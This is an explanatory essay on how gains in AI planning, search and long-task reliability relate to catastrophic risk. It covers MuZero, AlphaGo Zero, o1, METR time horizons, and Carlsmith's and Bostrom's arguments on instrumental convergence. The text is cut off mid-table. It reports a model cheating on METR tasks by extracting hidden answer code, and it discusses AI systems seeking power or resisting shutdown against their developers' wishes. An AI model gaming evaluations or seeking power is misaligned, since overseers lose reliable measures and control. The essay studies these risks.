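# How incremental gains in AI planning and search bear on catastrophic risk

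## What are planning, search and multi-step reasoning?

In artificial intelligence (AI), planning means choosing actions by predicting what different sequences of actions would lead to. It is one of the field's oldest problems, and in 1997 a program that looked ahead through moves and countermoves beat the world chess champion. More recently, research has shifted to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one piece at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained them to work through hard problems at length before answering and to carry out tasks that would take a person hours.

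Researchers disagree about how much gains in planning and search matter for catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Pessimists, who think advanced AI is likely to cause such harm unless its development changes course, see each gain as a step towards systems that pursue goals against human wishes. Sceptics think catastrophe is unlikely, or that progress in planning is weak evidence for it. The two sides were already arguing in late 2023 over press reports of an OpenAI project called Q*. Most of the disputed gains are modest, and knowing exactly what has improved helps in judging them.

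### Search needs a score

Search means generating many candidate actions or solutions, scoring them and keeping the best. In a puzzle that offers three options at every step and ends after four steps, the options form a tree with 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 complete lines, or paths from start to finish. In general, a tree with branching factor b (the options at each step) and depth d (the number of steps) has about bᵈ lines. This number grows exponentially with depth, so doubling the puzzle's length to eight steps raises it from 81 to 6,561. Chess, with roughly 35 legal moves per position and games of about 80 moves, has some 10¹²³ lines. Go, with about 250 legal moves per position and games of about 150 moves, has around 10³⁶⁰.

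No computer can examine all of that, so a search program has to discard most of the tree without looking at it. It decides what to keep using a scoring function, a rule that estimates how good a half-finished line is. Suppose the program in the small puzzle keeps only the two best-scoring positions after each step. It then scores three positions at the first step and six at each of the next three, for a total of 21, compared with 120 in the full tree. The program can also stop before the end of a line and use the score as an estimate of how it would turn out. But if the score is bad, the program can discard the winning line as easily as a losing one. Extra computation does little to fix this, because a wider search with a faulty score will often just find more of whatever the score overrates.

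### Planning needs a world model

Planning is search over predicted consequences. Before taking an action, the program has to predict what it would lead to, and whatever it uses to make that prediction is its world model. In chess and Go, the rules serve as a perfect world model, but outside games there is no such set of rules to program in.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues showed in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) that a program can learn a substitute for a game's rules. Their system, MuZero, turns the board or video-game screen into a list of numbers, its internal state. One trained function takes that state and a hypothetical action and predicts the next state and any points scored. Another predicts the promising moves and likely final result from each state. The internal states need not resemble a board, because they are trained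 only to help predict points, moves and results. At Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in. Planning helped much less on Atari video games, where scores rose slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate on Atari.

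Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps, each building on the last. It is broader than planning, which is one use of it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 340 and 68 is reasoning in steps but isn't choosing between possible futures.

### Go, with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) described as arguably the strongest Go player in history, makes a good test case because its designers rated the same system with search and without. At its core is a single neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training. Given a Go position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Around it runs a program for Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a small, lopsided part of the game tree by repeating a short routine:

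1. From the current position, walk down the part of the tree built so far, choosing at each point a move that has done well or that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.
2. On reaching a position not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it once.
3. Carry the network's estimate of the winner back up the path, updating the average result of every move along the way.

After many rounds the program plays the move it has tried most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the rule for step 1: pick the move with the largest value of Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N). Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network assigns it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. For example, with c = 1 and 100 tries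 from a position, a move A with 80 tries, Q = 0.55 and P = 0.5 scores about 0.61. A move B with 20 tries, Q = 0.50 and P = 0.3 scores about 0.64. The search therefore tries B next, although A has the higher average result.

Playing strength in Go is usually measured on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match, and a 400-point gap means odds of about ten to one. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives ratings for AlphaGo Zero from the 2017 *Nature* paper on the system. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Adding search, with no change to the network, raised the rating to 5,185, far beyond any human. With a gap of 2,130 points, the version without search would practically never win a game against the version with it.

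But the 3,055 is partly a product of search. During training, the program played against itself using search, and the training step then moved the network's unaided move probabilities closer to those the search had produced. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better targets to train on. Ord calls the two halves of this loop amplification and distillation. The system started from random play and, after 72 hours of training, beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none.

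### Four things "better planning" can mean

The phrase covers four different improvements, and evidence about one may not carry over to another.

A gain in planning or search can mean a better search program run on top of a model, as in AlphaGo Zero. Engineers write that program, so they can cap it or turn it off. Language models have a crude equivalent, which is to sample many answers and pick one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using this method on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. A model related to o1, the system described below, generated many candidate programs, and a selection procedure chose which 50 to submit. The model scored 213 points, while choosing at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold,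 using the contest's own grader to score the candidates instead of a selection procedure.

Planning can also be learned inside the network, with no separate program to inspect. MuZero played Atari games well even with only one simulation per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues took as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. But the score alone doesn't show whether the network looks ahead, because it could reproduce the moves a search would recommend without doing so, much as a strong player sees a good move at a glance.

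A third meaning is better reasoning in the chain of thought, the text a language model writes before or between its actions. People can read these intermediate steps, though they may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

Finally, people use the phrase for carrying out long tasks reliably. This is the work of agents, AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps and observe the results. For example, a coding agent drafts a plan, edits files across a project, runs the tests and revises. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. An agent can reach a longer time horizon without any gain in foresight, by making fewer mistakes or noticing them sooner, so a longer time horizon is not by itself proof of deeper planning.

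### How reasoning models work

Researchers knew by 2022 that language models do better on hard questions when prompted to write out their steps, and that sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer also helps. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, report that this sampling method raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The score stopped improving before 100 samples, because the method can only select answers the model already produces fairly often.

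OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, got further by using reinforcement learning to train the chain of thought itself. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a reward for good ones, and is adjusted to make rewarded outputs more likely. OpenAI disclosed few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek later published a method of the same general kind. Its R1-Zero model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training made attempts that earned more than the group's average reward more likely and the rest less likely. During training, accuracy and response length rose together. The model learned to think for longer without being programmed to, because longer working earned more reward.

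The other ingredient is test-time compute, the computation used while a trained model works on a problem. OpenAI found that o1 improved steadily with more training compute and with more test-time compute. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems with one attempt each, and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Most of the gain over GPT-4o therefore came with the first attempt, before any search over multiple answers. Later models have surpassed these scores.

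*o1 A Technical Primer*, which infers the method from OpenAI's announcement, concludes that o1 searches implicitly and runs no explicit search algorithm. On its account, training made the model better at trying an approach in writing, spotting a mistake and trying another. On that reading, o1 belongs mainly under the third meaning above and partly under the second. Ord notes that extra test-time compute helps most on problems whose answers can be checked objectively, as in much of mathematics and programming, and that many techniques reach a point where more compute no longer helps.

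### What "incremental" means

From here on, "incremental" describes a gain that improves an existing ability without introducing a new kind of system. Examples include running more simulations per move, using a better scoring function, and further training a model that already reasons in writing. Adding search to a program that had none is a bigger change, and o1 was arguably a borderline case when it appeared.

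The clearest example of incremental gains comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play it. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, without the sudden jump in ability that Jones had thought possible beforehand. Computation spent on training and on search during play was also partly interchangeable, and ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search.

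Smooth progress in ability can still produce an abrupt change in results. At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, a player needs about forty times as much compute to go from losing ten games in eleven against a fixed opponent to winning ten in eleven. Jones cautions that the smoothness may be specific to Hex, whose rules are very simple. It is also unclear whether real tasks behave like a match against a fixed opponent.

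### From a planning gain to a catastrophe

AI might lead to catastrophe in several ways, and planning plays a different role in each. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources of risk into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, such as those to human autonomy. Three routes to catastrophe appear in both. In loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In misuse, people direct a capable system towards mass harm, and the system works as they intended. In the gradual loss of human influence, companies and governments under competitive pressure hand over work and decisions to AI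 piece by piece, until they cannot take them back. Accidents inside an organisation, such as a leaked model, can contribute to any of the three.

Loss of control needs the longest argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts AlphaGo as a genuine planner, one that acts on a model of the world in pursuit of an objective. Yet nobody need fear it, because its model stops at the edge of the board. It has no representation of an off switch, or of the people who might use one. Superhuman planning is therefore not enough, and the path from a planning gain to this kind of catastrophe runs through further claims:

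1. The gain carries over from games and exams to long, varied tasks in the world.
2. Systems that can do such tasks behave as if they have goals, holding to an outcome despite obstacles.
3. Many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation (instrumental convergence), and the system's world model is broad enough for it to find them.
4. Systems built by actual training methods do seek those means, against their developers' wishes.
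5. People fail to notice, or fail to correct the behaviour in time.
6. The system gets past the remaining practical obstacles and causes harm on a catastrophic scale.

80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a profile for people choosing careers, argues the first two steps briefly, saying that longer tasks mean longer and more complex plans, and that in this sense the systems that carry them out will have long-term goals. Carlsmith is more cautious. He divides his version into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. In 2021 he put the probability that all six hold by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to above 10%. Even if each premise had a probability of 80%, the probability of all six would be only 26%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no such estimate and judges that the evidence, though growing, is still insufficient to determine reliably whether today's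 capabilities and tendencies would scale up to loss of control.

An incremental gain acts most directly on the first claim. It may also make the third and sixth more likely, because a better planner finds more means and gets around more obstacles. Its effect on the fifth could go either way. The other two routes depend on fewer claims. In misuse, a person supplies the goals, so that route does not depend on the second through fourth claims. The gradual route does not require a system that resists correction, but it does require agents reliable enough that handing them the next decision always looks sensible.

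## How far does a small gain in planning extend what AI can do?

A gain in planning bears on loss of control only if it carries over from games and exams to long, varied tasks in the world. METR, a research non-profit, has done the most to measure whether this happens. Since March 2025 it has published a chart of leading models' time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped win support for slowing AI development.

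### How METR measures a time horizon

The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out in detail, has five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (A geometric mean averages ratios, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.)
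3. An AI agent attempts every task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. For any task length, the curve gives the agent's estimated chance of success.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian write the curve as ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t. Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers fitted to each agent. The left side is zero when P is 50%, so the horizon is the t at which β log₂ t equals α. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. With that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete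 about 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take METR's human testers about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelancers, so an experienced employee who already knew the project would also finish sooner. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a large amount of work is not always a long task. Debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault, is a long task in METR's sense, and planning ought to help with that sort of work.

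### Growth before and after 2023

In METR's first dataset, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days with the new tasks and 165 with the old ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days with the new tasks and 109 with the old ones. The horizon has therefore grown much faster since 2023 than it did before. A doubling every 196 days multiplies it by about 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 131 days by about 7.

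The trend is faster partly because METR changed the tasks. On the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
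| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |

Later models have gone well beyond the table. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models,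 including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to its older rate in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable share of their computing budget. As of November 2026, the predicted slowdown had not happened.

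### How much weight the numbers can bear

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and the strongest models failed few of the tasks in the suite. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update raised the measurement limit by adding longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates too. The working-week figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

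The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the chart to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had overstated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the slope of the line would stay the same. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length. That could happen if METR used more skilled testers on hard tasks than on easy ones, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

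Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 26 models, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was within the flat range, so METR's chart probably overstates the progress made just after it. The later gains, from 30 minutes upwards, were harder to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

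Developers can also distort the result, sometimes without meaning to. *how to game the metr plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and it had made their topics public. A company that trained on similar material would have raised its model's measured horizon more than its general ability. Cheating by models has since become a bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended so heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating that no single figure was very informative.

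The most important limit for judging catastrophic risk is that the tasks are, in METR's word, "cleaner" than real work. Each is self-contained, has a clear standard of success and does not depend on other people. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ widely. Those for operating a computer by looking at the screen, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

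The November update tested some of what was missing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below it.

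Gains have clearly carried over from exams to long software tasks with checkable answers, but transfer to work that nobody can check automatically is weaker and much harder to measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for its internal work.

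### The dispute over whether language models can plan

In 2022 a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, released PlanBench, a set of puzzles in the style of classical planning. The solver receives a list of permitted actions, a starting situation and a goal, and must return a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the best-known set, the goal is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A short program can run the proposed plan and check whether it works.

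GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words but kept the logic the same, it solved almost none. Renaming makes no difference to a program that works from the rules, so Kambhampati concluded that language models were recalling approximate patterns from their training text and not planning. In the 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues proposed letting the language model suggest plans and having a separate, reliable program check them, which amounts to search with a sound scoring function.

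OpenAI's o1 changed the results within months. In September 2024 the same group found that a preview version solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved about 24% of larger problems, which needed plans of 20 steps or more. The group objected that o1 was expensive, often failed to recognise when a problem had no solution, and could not guarantee that its plans were correct, whereas a classical planner solved these puzzles cheaply and without error. These were fair objections to using o1 as a planner, but they no longer supported the claim that such models cannot plan.

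*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the pile was tall enough, even when the researchers supplied the procedure for solving it. Critics replied that some of the other puzzles had no solution, and that the tallest towers required more text than the models could output. Length alone can also cause failure, because n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish only 36% of the time without an error. Failure on a tall tower is therefore poor evidence about whether a model understands the puzzle.

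By late 2025, the gap with classical planners had closed on at least one test. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from the International Planning Competition as LAMA, a well-established planner that uses explicit search. Renaming the actions and objects lowered GPT-5's score, though less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models, so GPT-5 still depended somewhat on familiar wording. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra does well on many sequential puzzles without writing out any reasoning, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon under that restriction at between 8 minutes and an hour.

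### How small gains multiply

The arithmetic behind the Tower of Hanoi example also explains how a modest improvement can produce a large change in time horizon. Suppose that a task has n steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of what came before, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then p × p × … × p, or pⁿ. To find the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln 0.5, and so

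n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% the task can be about 138 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. When the success rate per step, p, is close to 1, this length is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles it.

Whether a gain counts as small therefore depends on how one reports it. A rise from 99% to 99.5% would barely change an exam score, but it halves the number of mistakes. Getting from 99% to 99.9% means removing nine mistakes in ten, which may take a lot of work. A rise from 50% to 60% looks large but extends the horizon only from one step to about 1.4.

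Sinha and colleagues tested this reasoning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, published in 2025. To separate carrying out a plan from devising one, they supplied the plan. A model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or foresight. Small models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Among models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed about 400. The title refers to the way progress seems to flatten out when researchers look only at short tasks, where most models already score close to 100%.

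This experiment supports the pessimists' view that a small improvement can greatly extend what an agent can finish. But the models did no planning in it, so it also shows that careful bookkeeping alone can let an agent complete longer tasks.

The same multiplication applies to tasks with a few hard stages. If a project has eight stages that must all succeed, and each has a 50% chance, the whole project succeeds 0.5⁸ of the time, or about 0.4%. If each stage improves to 60%, the project's chance of success rises to 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. A gain of one fifth at each stage more than quadruples the chance of success, though the project still fails about 98 times in 100. Each stage would have to succeed about 92% of the time for the whole project to have a 50% chance.

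The value of the rise from 0.4% to 1.7% depends on what happens after a failure. Someone who can retry freely would need about 256 attempts on average at the lower rate and about 60 at the higher one. If the first failure alerts a defender or uses up scarce materials, the improvement is worth very little. It is also worth little if the gain affects only some of the stages. If the agent has a 60% chance at each of seven stages but cannot do the eighth, its chance of completing all eight is still zero.

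### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord applied the idea to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, also published in 2025. He replaced steps with time and assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). The agent completes half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Ord found that this curve, which has only one number to fit, described METR's original data reasonably well.

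The model also predicts how an agent's horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, that means 39 minutes at 80% and less than 2 minutes at 99%. This drop follows from the same formula that makes success on long tasks sensitive to small gains.

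In this model, time horizons grow as the failure rate steadily falls. For the horizon to grow from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to a 40-hour week, the chance of failing in each minute of human work would have to fall by a factor of nearly 700. That large drop would take more than nine halvings in under four years, each of which might look incremental on its own.

### When steps are not independent

Real tasks break the assumptions behind these formulas in several ways, and the effects do not all point in the same direction.

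A model's failures are correlated across attempts at the same task. METR gives an example from GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on only about 1.6% of tasks. Much of the apparent randomness in its average success rate therefore comes from differences between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot. Slightly better reliability helps in the mixed third, but it may do nothing for tasks that need a skill the model lacks. A gain in planning might help more with those tasks, or it might be just as useless.

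Agents can also repair their mistakes. A programmer who makes an error on one line in a hundred still finishes long projects, because tests catch most of the errors. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes. Then only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, just as it would if the agent made a tenth as many mistakes. Ord found that people's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than they would if the risk of failure were constant, and he suggested that people may be better than AI agents at recovering from errors.

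Some evidence suggests that short tests can detect this ability to adapt. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built small artificial tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, traits they suspected underlie success at long tasks. Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. Brown and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so a high correlation doesn't establish that adaptability causes success at longer tasks.

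Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the model's accuracy on later turns fell as the number of errors rose. This happened with larger models too. Models that reasoned before each answer were mostly unaffected, so reasoning limits the effect of earlier errors as well as helping with the current step. Without such reasoning, p falls as the task goes on, and the simple formula overstates how far the agent will get.

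Comparing the two curves gives a rough idea of the net effect. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the half-life model predicts success on 6% of eight-hour tasks, while METR's logistic curve, with the average slope, predicts 23%. On 24-minute tasks, the half-life model predicts 87% and METR's curve 80%. Real agents thus fail more short tasks and finish more long ones than a constant risk of failure implies. Repair would produce this pattern, but so would variety among tasks of the same length, and the curve alone cannot separate the two. Either way, pⁿ helps explain why small gains can matter but is a poor estimate of how much they do.

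### The rising price of looking ahead

The formulas so far assume that the agent knows what to do next and only has to do it correctly. When it has to discover the right sequence of steps, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With b options at each step, a program that can examine C sequences can search to a depth of only ln C / ln b. Chess has about 35 possible moves per position, so ten times as much computation adds only about 0.65 of a move to the search depth.

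If a better scoring function allows the program to ignore all but two moves in each position, the same tenfold increase in computation extends the search by about 3.3 moves. A small improvement in judgement can therefore help more than a large increase in computation, and the advantage grows with depth. Cutting the options considered at each step from three to two makes a 20-step search more than 3,000 times smaller. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a modest planning gain to have large effects, but it holds only if the better scoring function seldom discards the winning line.

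Prediction errors set another limit. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and later predictions build on earlier ones, its forecast is more likely wrong than right after about 14 steps. Searching deeper then mostly compares futures that won't happen. Agents can partly avoid this by acting, observing the result and planning again, as MuZero did when it ran a new search before every move. But that works only where the agent can observe results quickly and undo a bad step. Replanning helps much less with an irreversible plan that depends on guessing how people will react a year from now.

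Sampling many answers runs into diminishing returns as well. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, then 10 attempts give a 65% chance that at least one works, 20 give 88% and 40 give over 98%. The benefit also depends on recognising the successful attempt, which is easy when the answer is a program that must pass a set of tests, but hard when it is a research proposal. Since attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same problems, actual returns usually fall faster than these figures suggest.

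Jones's 2021 experiments with the board game Hex remain one of the cleanest measurements of the trade-off. Jones varied both the amount of computation and the size of the board, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much training computation to reach perfect play, even though the last step, from 64 cells to 81, made the board only about a quarter larger. On a given board, a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Jones noted that the odds are the same in a very crude contest where each side draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins.

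Extra training could keep replacing search during play until the program examined only one position per move and so was no longer searching. A program can therefore keep a planning gain after the search that produced it is removed, as AlphaGo Zero's network did when it played without search. The amount of training needed to replace a given amount of search is probably different for language models.

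Time horizons have kept growing exponentially despite these costs, but so has the computation that developers use. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that computation historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons did before 2024. On those figures, each doubling of the horizon took roughly a doubling of computation. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, which the commentary attributes to reinforcement learning, which still added little to the total cost at the time. The future pace depends on whether developers can find similar savings, perhaps with AI systems doing part of the research, before the cost of scaling up limits them.

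## Does carrying out long tasks require having goals?

AI agents can now complete software tasks that take a person days, but that alone doesn't bring them into conflict with people. Loss of control also requires systems that hold to goals people did not choose. Pessimists have two main arguments for expecting such systems. The first is that a good enough planner with almost any goal will discover that power is useful. The second is that a system could not finish long tasks in a messy world unless it kept adjusting its actions to reach a target.

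### Why different goals lead to the same means

The first argument is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro described in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom listed five things that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. For example, a system meant to prove theorems and one meant to sell shoes could both use more computers, and neither can do its job if it is switched off.

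Carlsmith gives a careful version, which amounts to this:

1. A system chooses actions by predicting their consequences and favouring those that serve some objective.
2. In some situations, that objective differs from what the designers intended.
3. In some of those situations, gaining or keeping power would serve the objective.
4. The system's world model is good enough to reveal this.
5. Neither the objective nor the system's way of planning excludes such actions.
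6. Therefore the system will, by default, sometimes seek power that its designers did not mean it to have.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the fifth premise is a large assumption. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and gives the example of a system that runs an electricity grid. During certain storms it sends power only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This harms town B, but the system has not tried to take over more computers or stop engineers from overriding it. It might plan skilfully and still never consider such actions, perhaps because training had discouraged them. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but hard to arrange, because the system would have to keep ignoring options it could see would help.

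People are an obvious counterexample, since most plan well but do not spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that for most people the effort isn't worth it. Few try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, a planning gain matters because a better planner sees more routes to power and each route takes less effort. But ethics and law also restrain people, and AI developers may be able to train in similar restraints. Evolution was not aimed at producing humans who avoid seeking power, whereas developers can penalise power-seeking whenever they observe it.

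Carlsmith's main experimental example is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded one team of AI agents for staying hidden and the other for finding them. Both teams learned to seize movable blocks and ramps, although neither was rewarded for touching them. The hiders also locked away ramps that only the seekers could use. The experiment shows that trial and error can lead a system to acquire useful resources without anyone asking it to. It does not test the fifth premise, because the rules allowed agents to take the ramps and nobody was trying to stop them.

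### Where planning enters Carlsmith's case

Instrumental convergence is one part of Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe by 2070. His 2021 probabilities are below, each conditional on the rows above it being true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with advanced abilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 65% |
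| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
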